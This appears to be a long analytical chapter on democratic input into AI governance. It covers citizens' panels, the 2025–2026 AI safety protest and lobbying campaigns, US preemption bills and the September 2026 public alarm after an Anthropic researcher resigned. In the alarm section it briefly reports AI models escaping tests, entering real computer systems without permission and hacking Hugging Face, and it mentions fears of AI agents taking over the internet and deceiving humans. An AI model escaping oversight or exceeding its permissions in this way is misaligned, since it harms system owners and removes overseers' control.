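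The Belgian government, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, invited 60 randomly selected residents to a citizens' panel that spent three weekends on the future of AI in Europe. The panel produced a set of messages for politicians. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March, while the panel was still meeting, so the panelists could hope to influence how governments applied the law but not its text.

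Meta has run the largest exercises. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to hold online discussions about how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford's researchers surveyed participants before and after to measure how their opinions changed. A second forum in 2024 had about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In 2025 other companies, including Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, joined Meta for a forum on AI agents.

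Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, also from 2023, went furthest towards putting the public's words into a product. The company and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, and they cast some 38,000 votes. Anthropic merged duplicates, reworded some of the principles and trained a research model on the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the clauses in training a model that it released. The participants voted online without hearing evidence or talking to one another, so the exercise was closer to a detailed poll than to a mini-public.

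None of these groups met mainly to consider extinction. They provide evidence that ordinary people will give up their time to discuss AI sensibly, but only indirect evidence of how people would judge extreme risks.

### Objections to the method

Even if AI risk is too technical for a citizens' panel to estimate, the panel could still say what a government should do if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, and what it should do if the chance were 10%. The Cambridge review board of 1976 coped well with a dispute among biologists, but its members could question people who knew how the bacteria behaved. AI experts' own estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, while the average was 16.2% because some gave very high figures.

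Control of the briefing is a harder problem. Schubert's experiments suggest that one reminder about humanity's future could change a panel's view of how bad extinction would be. Omitting the reminder would not make the briefing neutral, because members would then tend to count only immediate deaths. In the Harvard results, newcomers changed their views most after an hour with one persuasive speaker, and most people picked by lot are newcomers. An advisory board drawn from both sides helps. Organisers could also give two halves of a panel different briefings and compare their answers before bringing them together. If the answers differed widely, officials would know not to rely on them.

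Critics also say that these groups are too small. If 5% of a population holds some view, the chance that nobody in a purely random group holds it is about 5% for a group of 60 and 57% for a group of 11. Small groups are also unreliable for measuring opinion. If exactly half the country wanted to pause AI development, support in a random group of 60 could easily fall anywhere between 37% and 63%. With 1,545 people, the range is about 47% to 53%. The second lottery improves these figures a little, but it cannot bring in people who ignored the invitation. A panel of 11 can show what reasons people find convincing, but not how many other citizens would agree.

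A citizens' assembly is inexpensive by government standards. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, far more than a poll but far less than the £100 million that Britain promised its AI taskforce in 2023. Time is a bigger constraint, because recruiting members and holding three or more weekend meetings takes months, and AI companies may release several models in that period. More ambitious schemes would take even longer. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving affected groups a veto over high-risk uses of AI, but their timetable for introducing the system runs for six years, and they accept that organisations may be unable to manage so much deliberation. A standing panel, already recruited and briefed, could respond within days, but its members would gradually become less like the public they came from, and lobbyists would learn who they were.

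### How much power the panels had

The most common complaint about mini-publics is that nobody has to follow their recommendations. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked for Meta, propose a framework that can make this complaint more precise. Called Democracy Levels, it grades how much of a decision an authority such as a company or government has handed over. They modelled it on the scale for self-driving cars.

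At L0 the authority decides alone. At L1 it asks for citizens' advice when it chooses, sets the question, and uses the answer as it likes. At L2 citizens write a proposal specific enough to carry out, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At L3 the authority has no veto. At L4 a particular event, such as a company's plan to deploy a new model, automatically starts a binding process. At L5 democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes.

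Applied to the four exercises, these definitions give low grades.

| Exercise | Participants | Who could ignore the result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 | Everyone | L0 |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | Belgian and EU politicians | L1 |
| Meta and Stanford forum, 2023 | 1,545 | Meta | L1 |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | Anthropic | L1 |

Collective Constitutional AI came close to L2 for the research model, because Anthropic trained that model on the public's principles with few changes. But the company had not committed to doing so, and it used only one clause in a model it released.

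The levels measure formal power, but a body with little formal power can still have influence. The Cambridge board would also get only L1, yet the city council wrote its recommendations into law. A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an authority to the conclusions of a badly informed or unrepresentative group could be risky, so they also assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to carry out the result, and whether the public trusts it.

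A government could still try L2 on extreme risk. It might ask a panel to set the highest chance of catastrophe that a company may impose on the public, and adopt that limit as a licensing rule unless parliament voted against it. The panel could reasonably decide that one in 10,000 is too high. Enforcing the limit would be much harder, because researchers who disagree as widely as those in the 2023 survey could not tell a regulator whether a new model exceeded it.

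## The dispute over a mass movement for AI safety, 2025 to August 2026

None of the citizens' panels on AI could make a government act, and voters who told pollsters that AI threatened humanity seldom mentioned it unprompted. Until 2025, most people who feared extinction from AI sought change through AI laboratories, officials and expert advice, which campaigners call the inside game. That year, more of them turned to the outside game, trying to build public pressure through voters, protest and the press.

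*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, attributes President Biden's executive order, the British AI institute and the testing requirements in the European AI Act to the "inside game" of influencing policymakers directly. But President Trump cancelled the order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. In August 2025, investors and technology executives also launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections), with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

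### A book, a statement and a march

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed course most sharply. In 2018 Nate Soares insisted that its work was not outreach. In September 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an immediate ban on research to make AI more capable.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI, while he was working on grants, why anyone should fund it rather than better-connected groups. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, favours gradual measures such as making companies more transparent. He noticed that MIRI and the gradualists each sincerely believed their position and also, conveniently, thought their message would persuade more people. The gradualists expected a moderate tone to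 keep officials and companies listening, while MIRI thought the public was tired of careful phrasing.

On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a statement that also asked for a ban. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories that day, including Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The number later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

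The 2023 extinction statement had proposed no policy, and the pause letter had called for a six-month pause. The new statement called for a ban with no end date and made public consent a condition for lifting it. It did not explain how to establish that consent. A poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly might give different answers, and Stefan Schubert's experiments on extinction suggest that a small change in wording could change a poll's result.

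Protest groups tried to turn such support into large demonstrations. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a worldwide pause in developing the most advanced AI, and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, a separate group, campaigns against superintelligence. In the autumn of 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike, one of them for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

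On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. They called on the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as a first step towards binding international rules. About 300 people marched. Pull the Plug counted 500 across the day, including a discussion afterwards, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The organisers called the march the largest protest yet to focus on AI.

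The marchers came for different reasons. Pull the Plug, whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how companies develop AI. A picture-book author had sewn a flag that accused AI of theft. Others worried about data centres, children or jobs. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, hardly mentioned AI and talked mostly about corporate power.

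The organisers still expect rapid growth. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and the group imagines a march of one million people in Westminster. Growing from 300 people to one million would take nearly 12 doublings, or almost seven years, even if a trend based on a few small protests continues. PauseAI UK's scenario also relies on an AI disaster that stops short of extinction but frightens millions of people, whom an organisation with volunteers in every city then brings onto the streets. This is a sensible reason to organise early, but success would then depend on a disaster that might never happen or might be too large to recover from.

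PauseAI UK has also worked through politicians. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment by not giving the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. The timing fits PauseAI's suggestion that the letter helped, but nobody at Google has been quoted as saying so.

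### ControlAI briefs Parliament

ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, systematically combines private lobbying with public campaigning. Its staff meet legislators privately, one at a time, then ask each to support a statement in public. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* displays supporters' names and faces. Politicians can ask basic questions in the private meeting without embarrassment, and their colleagues can see from the published names that taking a position is safe.

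The statement says that experts consider extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver the binding rules its government had promised. Before the campaign began, parliamentary staff and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez ignored them. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, one briefing after another. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and recruitment became easier. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 legislators had signed.

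The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest. They count 125 supporters by May 2026, 93 of them in the House of Commons or the House of Lords and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did the outreach, and nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already signed went on to sign.

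ControlAI also gives the public a tool for emailing politicians. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these brought in five to ten supporters. By that estimate, ControlAI recruited most of its supporters through private briefings.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. ControlAI's signatures have not led to a law, however, and it compares less well with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005. In that campaign, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand a climate law, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, though signing a motion commits an MP to little. The Big Ask had many times ControlAI's staff and a subject that most politicians already accepted. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008.

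In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Sobel also introduced a private member's bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Such bills rarely pass without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The link between campaigning and parliamentary activity is unusually well documented in this case because the campaigners helped write the texts.

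The number of signatures overstates support for a ban, because the signatories endorsed binding regulation and ControlAI later argued for prohibition. The legislators were recruited individually and signed a fixed text, but their aims differ, and some want things at odds with a ban. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Fortune that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, but also serious investment in Britain's own AI (Ahmed 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

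### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a much larger coalition would be impossible to steer. He published it in September 2025, two weeks before MIRI's book came out. He wrote that complicated arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn crowds, so organisers will have to appeal to people who are worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those people will stay for their own reasons, and their causes will be easier to campaign on than extinction. A politician can then satisfy the movement with a popular law that does nothing about extreme risks.

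Leicht's second objection is that a mass movement could struggle to change its demands. Nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe, and the answer changes with the technology. A movement formed in 2023 to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would soon have had an unworkable demand. A small group of experts can drop such a demand quickly, but thousands of volunteers who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and still judge their progress by counting deaths. Campaigners against extinction have no such count, so they cannot easily show their supporters that a new demand is better than the old one.

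Leicht also feared that building a movement would damage the support that already existed. Politicians take public worry seriously when they think it is spontaneous. If they learn that a few wealthy donors paid to organise some of it, they may dismiss the rest too. Opponents would also blame moderate researchers for what the most extreme protesters did, particularly if both took money from the same donors. Leicht preferred separate groups, such as young people, artists or workers, that had narrow causes and could help safety campaigners in particular fights.

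PauseAI's name partly addresses the fear of drift, because the group's demand is in its name. PauseAI UK says this protects it from the temptation to soften its message. But a fixed demand makes Leicht's other problem worse, because an organisation called PauseAI would find it hard to follow researchers if they concluded that a different measure would do more good.

### Votes against money

Supporters of a movement answer that expert access cannot counter industry money without the backing of voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First, who says AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with larger constituencies. He expects Congress to pass AI legislation eventually and thinks whoever has organised voters by then will shape it. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns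 the public about extinction from AI, wants campaigners to start with what families already worry about, such as their children and nearby data centres.

Advocates of a mass movement like to cite SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risks. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that the bill was the kind of moderate proposal insiders recommend, and that its moderation achieved nothing because companies fought it anyway. The milder SB 53 passed a year later without a mass movement, which complicates the example. But SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement, which tends to support the complaint that insiders win only what companies can tolerate.

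British records show how unequal expert access can be. lgonza found that between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is imperfect because ControlAI mostly sought out ordinary legislators rather than ministers, and a meeting does not prove influence. Still, a campaigner without voters' support would be competing for a minister's attention with hundreds of people who can offer investment.

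Leicht himself supplied some of the best evidence for this reply. In *The Devil You Know* (October 2025), he argues that the investors and executives allied with Trump get their way most easily when voters are not paying attention, since software engineers are few and mostly live in places Republicans will not win. Their influence shrinks as AI becomes a bigger political issue. Pepper Culpepper had found the same pattern in corporate takeovers. Leicht objects that whoever replaces them may understand AI less well and make worse policy.

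### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The first large test had come in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. Their proposed moratorium would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Leicht credits public opposition, which reached Republican senators through Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. He thinks the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine, and he thinks PauseAI played a tiny part compared with Bannon. The opponents included child safety groups, unions and conservative populists. This is good evidence that public concern can defeat the industry in Congress, but poor evidence that warnings of extinction did so, because most of the coalition was worried about other things.

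The margin is also misleading. Supporters of the moratorium had little reason to vote for it on the record once they could see that they would lose. And a coalition can agree to keep state laws without agreeing on what those laws should say. A parent who wants age limits for chatbots and a researcher who wants tests for dangerous models can both oppose the moratorium.

Passing legislation is harder. In October 2025, Leicht and another policy writer, Dean Ball, proposed that safety campaigners accept preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter, in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced models. Leicht wanted to settle quickly because he expected concerns about jobs and child safety to crowd out concern about extreme risks as voters paid more attention to AI.

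Shakeel Hashim rejected the idea in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He wrote that the moratorium's supporters had failed to find even 50 votes in the Senate, and that a new law would probably need 60. Democrats would insist on exceptions, and each exception would lose Republican votes. Campaigners who abandoned their allies would also confirm the suspicion that they were working with the industry, and would have no support in the next fight. He suggested a narrower trade in which Congress would override state laws only on the subjects its own safety rules covered.

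Trump was meanwhile demanding one national standard, and he followed this demand with an executive order in December 2025 (Jung, 2026). But Jung argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will require a compromise between the parties.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bargain

On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act and asked for comments before formally introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. They argued that only a law written by both parties would last, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* sets out the main terms.

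| Subject | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies report on safety much as California's SB 53 requires |
| Audits | Licensed outside auditors judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe are adequate |
| Federal testing centre | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets a legal basis and $100 million a year |
| Preemption | States lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but can still regulate their use |

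The draft's audits went further than SB 53. The draft gave auditors no power to make a company follow their advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. The line between developing and using a model was not always clear. A state law that requires a chatbot to be safe for children might affect how a company trains it, so Hashim thought the draft could override some child safety laws without replacing them.

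Safety campaigners disagreed about whether the trade was worth it. Several prominent groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed it. One group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal yet for the most advanced models, but thought its preemption would make the proposal do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. Leicht argued that the groups should take it more seriously because it would start building a federal regulator while there was still time.

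Other opponents wanted incompatible changes. Some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow, and House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the November elections. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported objections from industry and labour groups.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements hardly mentioned AI safety, and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. In *The Flood*, published the following month, Leicht took this as evidence for his theory. He argued that the very broad alliance the safety groups had joined to defeat the moratorium "can't be reoriented easily", because unions and child safety groups had no reason to give up state laws in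 return for audits of advanced models. He expected the advertisements to make other politicians wary of proposing compromises.

The episode supports Leicht's claim that a broad coalition finds it much easier to refuse than to bargain. But the groups that refused were professional advocacy organisations with staff in Washington, so the problem comes from relying on allies and would exist without any marches. They also had a defensible reason to refuse, since Congress might later offer the same safety rules for fewer concessions if public concern kept growing. Leicht accepted that this was a reasonable bet, and that the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway. Nobody can tell how much support the bill lost because of the groups' opposition.

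On 23 July Obernolte and others, including Trahan as a co-sponsor, introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. It turned the draft's provisions on audits and transparency into formal legislation, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and omitted the rest of the draft. The sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports, so the dispute over preemption was unresolved. Separating out the safety rules was close to what Hashim had recommended, and may mean that refusing the first offer worked. But no sponsor has said publicly that the groups' campaign caused the change, and the bill has only been introduced and may not pass.

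Campaigners cannot claim much credit for the Trump administration's new interest in safety either. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* cites a *New York Times* report that this ability changed the administration's mind about leaving AI companies alone. In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government tests of advanced models. He was under some public pressure from his own side, because Humans First had organised a letter from more than 60 of his allies asking the government to vet models. But officials pointed to Mythos, and they had ignored years of warnings before it appeared.

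### Polarisation and violence

A larger movement could turn AI into a party issue, as Dan Kahan's work on risk would predict. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who had worked on environmental policy, told Transformer that this had happened to climate change and that his group absolutely had to avoid it. By August 2026, AI had not clearly become a party issue. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both wanted limits on superintelligence, and ControlAI's supporters came from across British politics. In Washington, the sharper division was between Republican populists and the party's technology investors. Leicht reported a different problem: congressional leaders were advising members to say nothing about AI because heavy spending by both sides had made the subject dangerous.

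Violence is the more serious risk. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

In the early hours of 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He reportedly carried a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

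Those messages show that he took part in a public forum, but they are not evidence that PauseAI encouraged him. His writing does suggest, though, that fear of extinction mattered to him. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill eight billion people may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Most people who believe this reject that conclusion, because violence is wrong and would discredit the cause.

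The unilateralist's curse applies to a mass movement, since one person can act for the movement without its consent. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 people who hear that AI may kill everyone would turn to violence. The chance that at least one person does so is about 10% in an audience of 10,000 and almost 100% in an audience of a million. A group can expel dangerous members, but not people who have only read a book or watched a video.

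Transformer's article on the movement replies that organising makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something useful to do. It notes that decades of climate campaigning did not bring a similar rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging, though climate campaigners seldom say that a few named people will kill everyone within a few years. Silence would also do little to reduce the danger of violence now, because books and newspapers have carried the warnings for years. Some of the anger has nothing to do with extinction, and many of the people who cheered the attack on social media seemed to dislike billionaires more than they feared superintelligence.

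Organisers have more control over their own language. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words. Opponents can also pose as extremists from the movement. Leading the Future's advocacy arm admitted it was responsible for several fake Twitter accounts, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist and used violent language. It called the accounts parodies run by an outside contractor.

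The effect of such episodes on moderate campaigners depends on whether the public can tell them apart from radicals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactics, but the group drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate organisations then won changes in policy. She thinks violence is more likely to damage all campaigners' reputations. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates who are clearly separate from them, but doubts that AI campaigners, who often share donors and friends, would look separate enough.

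Even after the attack on Altman's home, Washington moved towards more oversight over the next two months. This is weak evidence that violence does little harm to the campaigners' cause, because Mythos appeared in the same month as the attack and its effect could easily have outweighed any damage to their reputation.

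## The public alarm of September 2026 and the US midterm elections

By August 2026, campaigners warning of extinction from AI could draw a few hundred people to a march. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, posted on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Within two days the post had more than 150 million views.

### Two weeks in September

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought their safety work was too weak to withstand competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because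 they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such technology, so his complaint was about input legitimacy as well as danger.

Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

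Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and the European Commission asked for global rules. But when reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was worried about losing the race to China, which he thought was about a year behind.

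On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be catastrophic but not existential, so his most specific warning was milder than Hubinger's. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his proposal that democratic countries agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, the only step he committed to taking without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

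Trump did not publicly change his position in September, when the heads of three leading AI companies all asked for restraint at once, although in the spring his administration had decided to set up voluntary tests because of a model that could break into software. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and said they came from "negative forces". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) records that he wrote on 14 September that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". At the United Nations on 22 September, he said that whoever won superintelligence would win.

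The next day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to release an advanced system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

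The ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, modifying their own functions and deceiving humans. This answers the common objection that nobody can recognise a superintelligence until it is too late to ban it. But a chatbot that can write a convincing lie can arguably deceive humans already, so the department would have to decide how much deception counts. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

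Coxon's resignation and the public alarm probably explain the attention the ban received better than they explain why it was proposed. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says that the sponsors had announced the bill earlier in September but does not give the day, so the announcement could have come shortly before or after 8 September. By 10 September, Sanders had already been working on legislation to pause AI, and two days is very little time to design a federal department. He had also introduced a bill in June to tax the stock of the largest AI companies.

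### Why this warning spread

Others had said much the same thing, often with better credentials. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier ones. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post drew about 25 times as many views as Leike's. View counts don't show how many people a post reached, and many views came from users who scrolled past, but that was true of the earlier posts as well.

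One explanation is that the public had become angrier about AI for other reasons. Several pollsters found that in February and March 2026 a majority came to oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anybody had an opinion about data centres.

Another possible explanation is that AI had recently done something alarming. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission, as PBS reported. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) thinks this gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. The theory of availability cascades would predict that such an example increases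 public alarm.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the muted response to a letter in July. After reports that two OpenAI models had escaped, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The public already disliked data centres and knew about an escape. The signatories were more numerous and more senior than Coxon, and they made a specific request. Yet the letter caused far less alarm, so something about the September warning must also have mattered.

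Coxon's story was simpler. A young man gave up a well-paid job, and a senior colleague who still worked at the company publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone. Those facts are easier to repeat to a friend than a phrase like "deliberately pacing".

Coxon also had help from the press. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before posting, and suspects that he also asked safety groups to spread the post. Joe Rogan's popular podcast released a long interview about AI risk the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination, not a mass political campaign, and doubts that anyone involved expected the result. Sharma and Leike could have briefed journalists too, and this kind of publicity usually fails.

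Luck probably accounts for some of the rest. In a cascade, a post that happens to do well in its first hour can end up far ahead of an equally good one. As Lichtenberg says, this happens with true warnings as well as false ones, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

### Numbers without evidence

Forlini complained mainly that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no proposal for a law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and thought the result would be terrible policy. Another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, observed that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public.

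The complaint is fair about Coxon's claim that two companies were behaving irresponsibly. A former employee could support that with dates, decisions and emails, though doing so might carry penalties under confidentiality agreements. The complaint is less fair about his claim that a future system might kill everyone. That system does not exist, so the evidence has to come from arguments and from the behaviour of present systems.

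Hubinger's figure has a similar weakness. He gave it as a personal estimate and did not show how he reached it. Hinton told the BBC that same week that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable", but this adds little independent support, because the two men move in overlapping circles and neither can check his estimate against past extinctions. Lambert, who also builds language models, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He takes cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological attacks much more seriously.

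Lambert explains the difference partly in social terms. He says people at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, work with a religious energy that distorts their forecasts. They also expect AI to speed up its own improvement enormously, while he expects human bottlenecks and the many things language models still do badly to slow progress. He grants that the same people have repeatedly been right about AI's progress. That record is a reason to listen to their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

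Some critics suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. That suspicion does not fit Coxon. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told the site that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up that money shows that he was sincere, though sincere people are often wrong. The suspicion fits Amodei somewhat better. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

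The most useful insider statement that week came from Hubinger, who said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He was reporting on his own field, as the person in charge of it. Readers who reject his 10% estimate can still ask why a company should be allowed to build something it does not know how to control.

### What the polls can show

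Pollsters went to work within days. Their questions covered at least three subjects: survival, the pace of AI development and data centres.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | More harm or more good in daily life? | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
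| CBS News, 18 September | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it, but do not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, before 10 September | Is building data centres rapidly a good thing? | 64% no |
| Economist/YouGov, before 10 September | A data centre in the local area | At least 71% opposed |

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the 73% in its headline. That is 12 points higher than the 61% Reuters and Ipsos found in 2023, but the two polls worded their questions differently, and someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat they think is unlikely.

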